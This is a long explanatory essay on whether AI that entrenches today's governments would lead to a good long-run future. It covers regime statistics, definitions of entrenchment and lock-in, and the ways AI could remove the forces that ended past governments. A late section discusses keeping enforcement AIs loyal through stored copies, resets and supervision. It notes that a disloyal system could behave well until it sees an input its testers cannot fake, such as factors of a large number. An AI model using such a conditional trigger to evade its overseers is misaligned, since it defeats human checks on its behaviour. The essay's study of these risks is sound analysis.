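# Would AI That Entrenches Existing Governments Lead to a Good Long-Run Future?

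## The question, and who governs the world now

Advanced AI could let today's governments keep power for far longer than any government has before. Whether that would lead to a good long-run future depends on what AI can do, what governments would do with it, and how good those governments are.

A state that exists today could, over some years, keep its present rulers and laws but hand the work of its police, army and civil service to AI systems. These systems would patrol the streets, collect the taxes, fly the drones and decide who gets a permit. They would obey the government, and they would not strike, desert or leak. They would not age either, because the government could copy the software to a new machine whenever an old one wore out, so a system could still obey in the same way five hundred years later. The rulers might die, but the systems would go on enforcing whatever rules of succession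 the rulers had left behind.

No state works like this now. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one route to it, in which a military trains its AI to be loyal to a head of state instead of to the law. Large undertakings have so far needed many people's help. The guide cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to run. Those people have to be willing, or at least not strongly opposed. With an AI workforce, a handful of people could do work on that scale without persuading anyone.

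### The kind of AI in question

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Because the first term is defined by effects and the second by abilities, AI can fit one definition without fitting the other. For example, AI that did all the world's desk work but could not fix a pipe might well be transformative without being AGI. The government described above needs something close to AGI, since otherwise it would still depend on people for the work AI could not do.

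Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues the goals its controllers intend, whether or not those goals are good. A secret police force has aligned AI if the AI finds every dissident the chief wants found. Most of the argument about entrenched governments assumes that AI will be aligned, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Setting aside the danger that AI will act against its controllers isolates the political question of whether governments' goals are good enough to entrench.

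*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dangers would remain even if AI were aligned. It disputes the view, held by some people who expect very capable AI, that alignment is the only question because AI will either escape control, and humanity will lose everything, or obey and solve all the other problems. One danger the paper lists is takeover by the humans who control the AI. Another is speed. AI that can do the work of researchers might pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human brains, courts and legislatures would keep their old pace. To illustrate the strain, the paper imagines the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. This isn't evidence that the acceleration will come. If it does, people may have to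 settle who commands an AI army in about as much time, and may find the decision hard to reverse.

At the end of 2026, AI writes software, helps with research and does a good deal of office work, but nobody has built AGI in the sense above. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) think the AI boom is offsetting the damage to world growth from more expensive oil and gas, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The Fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, expects AI to improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs over time. Researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours cites an older survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave 2116 as the 50% date when asked about all human occupations. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 69-year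 gap suggests that the wording greatly affected the answers, and neither date deserves much weight.

### Who governs now

"Existing governments" can mean three things: states, regimes (the rules by which people gain and use power in a state) and office-holders. In Malawi in 2025, the president lost an election and accepted defeat, which replaced the office-holders but left the regime in place. In Syria, the fall of a dynasty ended a regime, but the state survived. *Freedom in the World 2026*, the American organisation Freedom House's yearly survey of political rights and civil liberties, still places Syria in its lowest category, Not Free, despite one of the year's two largest gains. A ruler can entrench one of the three without the others. For example, a constitution that AI enforced for ever, elections included, would entrench a regime while guaranteeing that office-holders kept changing.

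The fullest count of regimes comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. It sorts countries into four types. Closed autocracies hold no real multi-party elections for those who rule. Electoral autocracies hold them, but not freely or fairly. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections, and liberal democracies add effective checks on the executive and a strong rule of law. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these shares of the world's population at the end of 2025:

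- closed autocracies, 28% (2.3 billion people)
- electoral autocracies, 46% (3.8 billion)
- electoral democracies, 19% (1.6 billion)
- liberal democracies, 7% (0.6 billion)

About three in four people live under autocracy, up from one in two in 2005. The split between countries is much closer, with 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and several countries are so close to the line between the two that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

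The population figure depends heavily on how India, which has 18% of the world's people, is classified. Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy. If they classed it as a democracy, the share of people living under autocracy would fall from 74% to about 56%. Freedom House, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on 25 indicators, gives India 62 and rates it Partly Free. Its staff write in HeraldNet's *It's a free country* (2026) that only 21% of people live in countries rated Free, down from 46% in 2005. India's loss of the Free rating also accounts for most of that drop. Both measures show change in the same direction, and both put most people outside full democracy.

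The type of rule also seems to change slowly at either end of the scale. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 still are, and 71% of those it rated Not Free have stayed Not Free. Partly Free countries have changed more, with fewer than half keeping that rating and more falling than rising. These ratings don't measure how long a particular government lasts, since a country can replace one dictator with another and remain Not Free.

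Counting people and countries doesn't show how unequal states are in size and wealth. The table gives the regime types and freedom scores of four large states, along with their 2025 shares of world population and output. The shares come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

| State | Regime type, per Nord and colleagues | Score, per Freedom House | Share of population | Share of output |
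|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | closed autocracy | 9 | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| United States | electoral democracy | 81 | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| India | electoral autocracy | 62 | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| Russia | electoral autocracy | 12 | 1.8% | 3.4% |

The euro area, with 21 governments, produces another 11.4%, and Japan 3.3%. These output shares are measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, the United States moves ahead of China. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on the IMF's October forecasts, puts the United States at $32.64 trillion this year and China at $21.55 trillion, or roughly 25% and 17% of the world total.

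Output measured at purchasing power parity is the better guide to how many police officers or home-built drones a state can afford, while output at market exchange rates is the better guide to what it can buy abroad. Imports matter a great deal for AI because most countries buy their chips from abroad. According to IMF figures in The Korea Times, the United States and China together make up more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. Output is only a rough measure of power, since Russia's nuclear arsenal makes it more powerful than its output suggests.

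V-Dem classifies China as a closed autocracy. The United States has just lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Nord and colleagues attribute this to a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency, though they find that US elections have so far held up. Freedom House still rates the United States Free, but its score is 12 points lower than in 2005.

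### The central argument

Entrenchment means making a holder of power, or a rule, harder to remove than it would otherwise be. The case against letting AI entrench the governments just described is as follows.

- **P1.** AI can make a government's hold on power last far longer than any has lasted.
- **P2.** Some present governments are likely to use AI in this way.
- **P3.** Present governments, and the values they embody, fall far short of the best available.
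- **P4.** Entrenched power would stop the corrections that could close the gap.
- **P5.** The realistic alternatives leave more room for improvement.
- **Conclusion.** Entrenchment is unlikely to produce good long-run outcomes.

P1 is about how long power could last, not how few people hold it, since a broad coalition could entrench itself and a dictator could fall within a week. P2 requires only that some governments try to entrench themselves. 80,000 Hours makes a similar prediction about any small group that gains power through AI, including companies, but P2 covers only governments that already have power.

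P3 is a value judgement that measures present governments against what people could achieve. A government could be better than any before it and still fall far short of this demanding standard. The corresponding standard for the long run is a near-best future, which achieves most of the value that was achievable. Someone could accept P3 for China but reject it for Denmark, and would then have to ask which government AI is more likely to entrench.

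According to P4, an entrenched government would prevent corrections, which are changes of ruler, law or moral belief, including those its own people would welcome on reflection. P5 compares entrenchment with the alternatives, which could include more of the turnover seen in history, new institutions that nobody has yet designed, war, or a company seizing power with its own AI. P5 requires only that the alternatives leave more ways to improve, not that they start out better.

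The conclusion depends mostly on P3 and P4, which together describe an order that starts far from the best and cannot move closer. P1 and P2 make this a practical worry. If P1 is false, we face only the old problem of long dictatorships, which are bad but have so far always ended through death or revolt. P5 turns the conclusion into a reason to choose something else. A defender of entrenchment could therefore accept the first four premises and dispute only P5, arguing that entrenchment is a poor option but still the best one available.

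### Why duration matters so much

A flaw in a government does harm every year the government lasts, so the total harm depends on both the size of the flaw and the number of years. Suppose a tyrant reigns for 40 years and destroys half the value each year would otherwise have held. The loss is 20 years' worth of value. Now suppose a much milder government lasts a million years and loses 1% of each year's value through some injustice it never recognises. That loss is 10,000 years' worth, 500 times as much. Even if the milder government had only a one in a hundred chance of lasting that long, the expected loss would be 100 years' worth, five times the tyrant's.

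We can make the same point in terms of risk. If a government has a constant chance *h* of ending each year, it lasts 1/*h* years on average, and a flaw that loses a fraction *c* of each year's value loses *c*/*h* years' worth in expectation. For a 1% flaw, the expected loss is half a year's worth of value if the yearly chance of ending is 2%, and 10,000 years' worth if it is one in a million. P1 amounts to the claim that AI could make *h* very small. When *h* falls far enough, lock-in has occurred, meaning that far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

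This arithmetic gives a year in the far future the same weight as a year now, which not everyone accepts. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, the million-year flaw loses about one year's worth of value and the tyrant's reign about sixteen and a half, so the tyrant is worse again. Many philosophers reject such discounting because a person's suffering matters equally whenever it happens, and the central argument relies on the same view. The arithmetic also assumes that every year contains the same amount of value. If later centuries hold many more people than this one, the long-lasting flaw is even worse.

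A government that lasts longer has more time to do good as well as harm. If it got nearly everything right, the numbers above would be a reason to entrench it.

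## What it means for power to be entrenched or locked in

AI that entrenches a government could preserve its office-holders, the regime, the state, the system of many states, or the values that power serves. These five often last together, but history has examples of each lasting without the others, so we need to know which would last before asking whether a government deserves to.

### Five things that can last

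Getúlio Vargas, president of Brazil, stayed in power by replacing the 1934 constitution, which barred him from re-election in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and introduced another that gave him more time and more power. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a study of national constitutions since 1789, contrast him with the presidents of Mexico. The Mexican constitution of 1917 has outlasted many presidents, none of whom has broken its one-term limit.

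States outlast regimes. France's constitution of 1791 lasted little more than a year, and *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) counts fourteen more since, but the country is still France. The system of many states, in turn, outlasts individual states. When the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up, the system continued with more members than before.

Values can outlive every state that upheld them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that the people who wrote the Bible still influence the world because they could write, though the states they lived in are long gone. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the persistence of values matters much more than that of any individual or regime. This seems right for the long run, because a succession of cruel rulers with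 the same aims could do as much harm as one who never died.

### When is power entrenched?

Entrenchment makes political change harder than it otherwise would, or should, be. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes this from persistence, using the example of laws against murder, which have lasted because nearly everyone still wants them. Similarly, a party is entrenched if it would stay in office even after most voters turned against it, but not merely because it keeps winning with their support.

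Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules for changing laws or rulers, such as a requirement that only a two-thirds majority can repeal a particular law. Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians can get the same result by functional means, which leave those rules alone but change who is able to compete for power. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which usually fund and organise Democratic campaigns, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. AI would offer many functional means. A government could keep its election laws and use AI to find out about every protest before it starts.

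Whether a change is harder "than it otherwise would be" depends on what it is compared with. Levinson and Sachs find that lawyers commonly use two comparisons. The first is with how hard the change would be if a simple majority could decide it. The second is with how hard it was to set up the arrangement in the first place. The US Constitution is entrenched by the first comparison, because amending it takes supermajorities, but it may not be by the second, because adopting it took supermajorities too.

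For entrenchment by AI, a better comparison is the same government without the AI. Neither of the other comparisons suits a dictatorship that seized power by force and never sought majority support. The majority comparison has another problem, because Levinson and Sachs take people's preferences as given, however they came to have them. MacAskill thinks that a dictatorship with AGI would probably have its population's support, because it could design its citizens, most of them digital, to support it. A majority would then want the dictator, so by the majority comparison the dictator wouldn't be entrenched at all. Compared with the same dictator without AI, who couldn't design citizens, this one would be about as entrenched as anyone could be.

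Entrenchment can protect good things as well as bad. The sociologist Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, sees much of today's politics as a struggle to make changes that are hard for opponents to undo. He told DiMaggio, in *Democracy’s Long Game*, that he uses the word neutrally, for the rule of law and state pensions as much as for privilege. He also said that entrenched things are hard to reverse but not necessarily permanent. American slavery is one of his cases. In 1860 Americans had more money invested in slaves than in railroads and manufacturing combined, but the Civil War ended slavery within a few years.

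### How long constitutions last

National constitutions give a rough idea of how long political rules have lasted without AI. Elkins and colleagues identified 792 new constitutions adopted in independent states between 1789 and 2006, and estimated their mean lifespan at 17 years. About 7% last less than two years, half are likely to be gone by age 18, and 19% reach 50. The risk falls somewhat with age, but Sweden replaced a constitution that had lasted 165 years.

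If half of all constitutions end within 18 years, a constitution has about a 4% chance of ending each year. To last a million years on average, it would need a yearly chance of one in a million, which is nearly 40,000 times smaller. In the extreme case, P1 would require AI to reduce the chance by that much.

The average lifespan of a constitution varies widely by region. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, finds a mean of 43 years in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, against 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years, though many of the others had been enacted less than a century earlier.

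A constitution's lifespan is also an imperfect measure of a regime's. Chile's 1980 constitution, adopted under the dictator Augusto Pinochet, survived the country's return to democracy, though it was heavily amended. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions after 1844, but Elkins and colleagues describe its rule as authoritarian throughout. Someone who judged regimes by counting constitutions would conclude that Chile's was stable and the Dominican Republic's kept changing, which is nearly the opposite of what happened.

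Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, against 13% for one that is hard to amend. These figures come from a statistical model, and calmer countries may simply choose more flexible rules. But it is plausible that entrenching each clause puts the whole constitution at risk, because a leader who can't change it has a reason to get rid of it. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia lifted limits on their terms by amendment, and their constitutions survived. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, whose opponents in the legislature blocked amendment, replaced the whole constitution in 1999.

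Constitutions that are easy to change have tended to last longer than rigid ones, but this pattern depends on leaders being able to throw a constitution out. If AI systems enforced the constitution and controlled the army, a rigid one might last as long as a flexible one. The historical record would then be a poor guide, and people who wanted a constitution to last would lose one of their best reasons for making it easy to change.

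### Lock-in and path-dependence

Entrenchment comes in degrees, whereas lock-in is an event. Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if its outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a real chance. Their examples include human extinction and many independent groups setting off into space in different directions, after which nobody could ever coordinate them all again.

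Finnveden and colleagues define this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict such things as the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. Lock-in happens when this observer's forecast narrows. If the uncertainty were only our own ignorance, merely learning more about the future would count as locking it in.

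Global value lock-in worries them most. Powerful actors might adopt many different values before it, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller range, and it is very unlikely that any will adopt values from outside that range. A lock-in needn't last forever to matter, since one that ended when aliens arrived after a billion years would still have shaped most of history.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) writes about humanity becoming locked into a bad set of futures, such as a dystopia from which it can't recover. According to Finnveden and colleagues, he defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future being "almost impossible to change". This is closer to what the word suggests, but it leaves open who would make the change. Suppose a government builds AI prison guards that could easily open the doors but have no wish to, while the prisoners can't open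 them at all. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition because we would first have to decide whose options count, which is especially hard when someone has created beings that dislike certain changes.

They admit that their definition has a weakness too, because it treats two very different societies alike. One fixes its laws for ever after an afternoon's debate. The other thinks about its values for ten thousand years, settles on an answer and stays willing to hear objections, though it is unlikely to meet a new one. Both count as lock-in because uncertainty about the future has fallen sharply in each. Ord's definition does better here, because people in the thoughtful society could still change course. When judging whether a lock-in is good, it therefore helps to ask both how far the likely futures have narrowed and whether people who came to want a change could still get one.

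MacAskill prefers the term "path-dependence", meaning that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. He prefers it to "lock-in" because "lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never will. For example, a ruling party might have full legal and practical power to free its subjects and still not have done so after ten thousand years. He thinks Finnveden and colleagues give the best available definition of lock-in, but on that definition lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line where it begins.

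An outcome can be stable without being path-dependent. If every society that thought for long enough reached the same moral views, those views might last forever, but they wouldn't depend on any particular earlier event. Which government held power in the century when people built AGI would then matter much less, unless that government stopped people from thinking for long enough to reach those views.

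MacAskill also describes how modest entrenchment could grow into lock-in. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably keep power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. If the periods keep doubling, seventeen of them cover more than a million years. But the process could fail at any stage. If each stage has a 95% chance of success, the leaders have about a 42% chance of getting through all seventeen, and at 80% a stage this drops to about 2%. For the process to work reliably, the leaders have to get better at keeping power with each stage.

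### Few rulers and long rule

Power is concentrated when a few people hold most of it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme only if it severely disempowers a majority of people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This is a sensible way to identify the worst risks, but it makes duration part of the definition. The central argument treats concentration and duration separately, and either can occur without the other.

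| | Lasts briefly | Lasts long |
|---|---|---|
| **Few hold power** | Nazi Germany, which fell after 12 years | A Soviet Union run by copies of Stalin (imaginary) |
| **Many hold power** | Brazil under its 1934 constitution, which lasted three years | Norway under its 1814 constitution, still in force |

In MacAskill's imaginary case, Stalin uploads his mind or trains a close AI imitation of it, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could be a copy of him. Norway's place in the table reflects how the country is now. Before 1913, women there couldn't vote in national elections on the same terms as men.

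People can also entrench themselves without concentrating power further. Levinson and Sachs note that in the United States, legislators from both main parties sometimes agree on electoral boundaries that keep all their seats safe. The number of people in power stays the same, but it becomes harder to vote any of them out.

### Four hard cases

Suppose AI enforces a constitution forever but voters can amend it. In Finnveden and colleagues' terms, the constitution is stable in the face of everything except the voters' decisions. This locks in the method of making law but not the law's content. But if voters can also amend the rule that gives them the vote, one bad election could end the arrangement. Even if the chance of that were only one in a thousand each year, it would take about a thousand years on average to happen. If voters can't amend that rule, part of the constitution is permanently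 beyond anyone's power to change. The US Constitution has a small example in its guarantee of equal votes in the Senate, which no amendment can take from a state without its consent.

A hegemon, meaning a state, alliance or other body that no rival can challenge by force, might keep changing its own government. MacAskill imagines the United States or China becoming one after building aligned superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He thinks the hegemon's regime might later change dramatically, but that which of the two countries became the hegemon could still matter for the very long run. The state would be entrenched in such a world, even if no office-holder, and perhaps no regime, was. Under Ord's definition, the answer depends on which people we ask about. If the hegemon holds free elections, its citizens can vote for a different future, but everyone else has to live with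 the result.

Power can be locked in without becoming more concentrated than it is today. If defence became so much easier than attack that some two hundred states kept their present borders for ever, conquest would no longer change who governs whom, but nobody would rule the world. Values might still change, since each country could have its own revolutions, reforms and new religions. But if every government also used AI to entrench its regime, the world would keep roughly the mix of regimes it has now, in which most people live under autocracy. This could be a global value lock-in even though the governments disagreed with one another, as long as none of them was likely to adopt a value that none of them holds today.

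A dictator who may yet step down is the hardest case for these definitions. Suppose the chance of permanent global dictatorship is 5%, and then someone seizes control of the world, raising that chance to 60%. The dictator might still give up power or have a change of heart, though MacAskill thinks serious reflection becomes less likely when nobody can make a ruler listen to opposing arguments. By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, the question of permanent dictatorship hasn't locked in. The outcome is even less certain than before, since 60% is closer to an even chance than 5%. Change isn't almost impossible in Ord's sense either, at least for the dictator. But the seizure of power has made permanent dictatorship twelve times as likely, and path-dependence is the only one of these ideas that describes what went wrong.

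## How AI could remove the causes that ended past governments

P1 depends on how small AI could make *h*, a government's yearly chance of falling. If *h* is constant from year to year, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, which equals one half when *h* is about 0.69/*T*. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, a government would need a yearly risk of about 7 in 10,000, and to have even odds of lasting a million years, about 7 in 10 million.

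Most governments have faced far higher risks, because they could lose power in many ways. *AGI and Lock-in* examines several of these and which of them would remain in a world with AGI. If AI could remove most of them, the short lives of past governments would be weak evidence about how long future ones could last.

### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed it. The Khmer Rouge, which killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people, held power for only four years before losing a war with Vietnam.

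Outsiders can also unsettle a government without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose work Finnveden and colleagues draw on, argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their own system because they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

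Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* identifies competition between societies as the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove, since governments with advanced AI could still attack each other or bargain under the threat of attack. But AI might give one state such a large lead that no other state could fight it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes how that state could then conquer its rivals or threaten them into submission. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to strike first, so the period before any state had a decisive lead could be especially dangerous for governments.

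### Ageing and succession

Both Soviet and Chinese communism became milder after their most murderous leaders died. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin. Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, let people go back to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan, previewing a book chapter for Econlib (2005), calls succession the key to how long totalitarian regimes last. He thinks that to keep up with freer countries, these regimes have to let future leaders learn about the outside world, which makes those leaders less committed to the regime.

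Caplan also argues that revolutions reward bloodthirsty risk-takers who believe in the cause, while stable regimes attract cautious careerists. In a later Econlib post, he writes that the careerists vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. On this view, the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation weren't cruel enough to save it. Caplan writes in Econlib (2010) that Stalin would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Caplan has estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never aged.

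Anders Sandberg, the Oxford researcher they interviewed, disagrees. He used a database of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the yearly chance of losing power, then calculated what would happen if rulers didn't age. Authoritarian leaders, who averaged roughly 12 years in power, would gain only about four more. Few of them lose power by dying of natural causes. Their risk of losing power is highest just after they take it, falls as they get rid of competitors, and then slowly rises again. The powerful people around them are usually the ones who remove them.

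An average gain of four years could include some very long reigns. If one dictator in a hundred gained 400 years and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years. We can't learn much about such cases from historical data, because every dictator who wasn't removed by others has so far died of old age.

Caplan and Sandberg also measure different things. Sandberg's model counts a loss of power when a general deposes a dictator and rules in the same way, even though the regime has survived. Caplan is interested in whether the regime changes, and the evidence on that is also mixed. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Stalin's successors could have chosen deep economic reform soon after his death, but Soviet leaders kept the command economy from 1930 to 1985 with only cosmetic changes. China's Communist Party still rules fifty years after Mao died. Succession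 seems to have changed how these regimes behaved more reliably than it ended them.

Even if Sandberg is right, ending ageing could greatly lengthen dictators' reigns if the other risks to their power also fell. Suppose a dictator has a 6% chance each year of losing power to colleagues and a 2% chance of losing it to old age, with both risks constant for simplicity. The average reign is 12.5 years. Ending ageing raises it to nearly 17, which is close to Sandberg's result. Now suppose AI does the work of the generals and police chiefs, and this cuts the risk from colleagues to 0.1%. Ending ageing then raises the average reign from about 48 years to 1,000.

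Past rulers have tried to extend their lives. 80,000 Hours mentions Kim Il-Sung, who had blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, who spent millions in state funds on research that reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink. AI could speed up medical research enough for future rulers to succeed. Rulers might also copy their minds into software, or leave instructions for AI systems to follow after they die.

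The economist Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that living forever wouldn't make anyone's values stable. People change their values during their lives, and so do cities, firms and nations, which have no fixed lifespan. This is a good objection to relying on an immortal dictator, who might become a different sort of person after three hundred years. It applies less clearly to a system designed to prevent such changes.

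### New technology

Farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped spread Protestantism. Both changes altered which values and institutions could succeed, without requiring anyone to attack a government.

Technology would stop having such effects once people had invented all the major technologies, a point Finnveden and colleagues call technological maturity. The effects might fade earlier if AI systems were equally good at gaining wealth and military strength whatever their final goals. A government's beliefs then wouldn't put it at a disadvantage, since its AI could adopt whatever methods worked best.

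Before that point, AI would probably make technology more disruptive than ever. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AI sped up both invention and politics, people might live through many wars and shifts of power in a single lifetime. Even rulers who only wanted to survive into old age might then have to make their governments far more stable than today's. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay on path-dependence, adds that new biological weapons or very persuasive ideologies could give rulers a reason to introduce widespread surveillance. So new technology may threaten existing governments most just before it stops threatening them, and some governments that AI could have entrenched may fall before then.

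### Rebellion

In 1989, strikes spread through the Soviet Union. *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (Harrison 2002) models a dictator and a producer as players in a game, and finds that harsh coercion can keep an economy stable and productive. But that stability depends partly on the dictator's reputation. When people expect punishment, most obey, so the dictator has few to punish. If coercion becomes harder and people stop believing the threats, obedience can collapse quickly. Harrison finds the Soviet facts consistent with the strikes having set off such a collapse. This may fit Caplan's explanation, since strikers have less to fear from a leader who is reluctant to shoot.

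AI would make coercion cheaper. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of a separate human-level AI watching every person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, more than five times world output per person. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after two decades, and AGI would probably make the world much richer in the meantime.

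A government wouldn't need to watch everyone closely, because it could look mainly for people acquiring weapons or organising. If AI also did the work that soldiers and taxpayers do now, a strike would no longer stop the state from functioning. New technology could also help rebels, for example by making it easier to share information in secret. But they would need to keep finding gaps in the surveillance, and the government would learn from each one.

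### An institution that runs on AGI

A government could go further and stop depending on any particular ruler by creating an AGI-based institution, in which AI systems built to uphold the institution's goals or rules do the essential work. MacAskill imagines a hegemon that wants to enforce its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then stores copies of the AGI in many places. The hegemon's police and military AI obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal forces, and take disputes to this AGI. Officials also reload the original version from time to time to check that the working systems still follow it.

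The table shows how confident Finnveden and colleagues are that each part of such a scheme is feasible.

| Step | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| Store the goals and copy them without errors | The argument seems solid |
| Give enforcement to AI that shares the goals | Less certain, but probably achievable with enough time and effort |
| Check that learning hasn't changed the goals | Less certain, but more likely than not to succeed |
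| Suppress rivals after gaining dominance | The argument seems solid, except against alien civilisations |

The institution would store a mind, either an AI or a software copy of a human brain, that could interpret its constitution. Storing only the text wouldn't be enough, because judges can give old words new meanings. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

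Copying such a mind accurately is a familiar engineering problem. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each bit, regularly compares them, and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, the chance that at least two change before the next check is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce that chance further. An earthquake could damage several copies at once, so the institution would keep them far apart. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

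Hanson objects that software rots even though it doesn't age. A program can stop working even if none of its bits change, because the machines and other programs around it have changed. Error correction can't prevent this, so a government that preserved its original AI perfectly would still have to keep it working in a changing world.

Enforcement depends on solving the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that already dominated the world would need to solve only an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would need to control a superintelligence. The institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing AI. It could also tolerate small errors. For example, AI that enforced a weapons ban could judge some borderline cases differently from its makers, provided it stopped the serious violations. If people fail to solve even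 this version, ordinary politics probably won't continue either, because misaligned AI may take control.

The hardest problem is value drift, a gradual change in what the AI systems are trying to achieve. They have to keep learning to do their work, and what they learn might change their goals. Suppose a constitution forbids cruelty to persons, and three hundred years later there are digital minds that nobody imagined when it was written. After centuries of studying these minds, an AI concludes that they are persons. It may have applied the rule correctly, or its idea of a person may have drifted.

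The institution could restart the stored original, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for a ruling. Because the presentation of a case can affect the answer, the institution could brief many copies separately and give them the arguments in different orders. In everyday work, it could reset systems often, test them in simulated crises and have less-informed copies supervise them. If the copies couldn't agree, it could choose a safe but less than ideal option.

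These methods have limits. A vote among copies removes random errors but not a mistake they all share. A disloyal system could also behave well until it saw something that testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Finnveden and colleagues would deal with this by examining the system's internal workings and supervising it more closely whenever something unprecedented happened. They admit they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Hanson doubts that AGIs' values will be neatly separated from the rest of their thinking, but most of these checks are meant for AI without that separation.

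An institution that still feared drift could ban troublesome ideas or halt technological change. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could stagnate in this way. Such stagnation is plausible, but it is grim because the ban would also stop people from discovering that the original values were wrong.

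Suppressing rivals would be easier than any of this for an institution that already had uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing army, and from escaping into unclaimed parts of space. It might also have to ban AI better than its own. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because if a single system ran everything, one successful hack could do worldwide damage.

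Natural disasters would seriously threaten an institution over a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the risk of extinction or permanent collapse from natural causes is about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so an institution would have to be hardier than humanity is now to have an even chance. AI could probably make an institution that hardy, since it doesn't catch human diseases. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until it cleared.

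Nobody has built anything like this institution, so any overall probability is little more than an informed guess. Setting aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think a society could probably last a trillion years, and would give this at least a 20% chance. 80,000 Hours gives a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible within roughly the next century, an estimate that also has to account for the possibility that AI progress falls short.

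### Lock-in escape velocity

A government wouldn't need all these methods at the start. MacAskill describes leaders whose periods of secure rule keep doubling, and he says they have reached "lock-in escape velocity." The first seventeen periods add up to about 1.3 million years. Whether the leaders last that long depends on the risk they face in each period.

| Risk in the first 10 years | Risk in later periods | Chance of passing 1.3 million years | Chance of lasting for ever |
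|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | stays at 5% | 42% | 0% |
| 5% | halves each time | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | stays at 20% | 2% | 0% |
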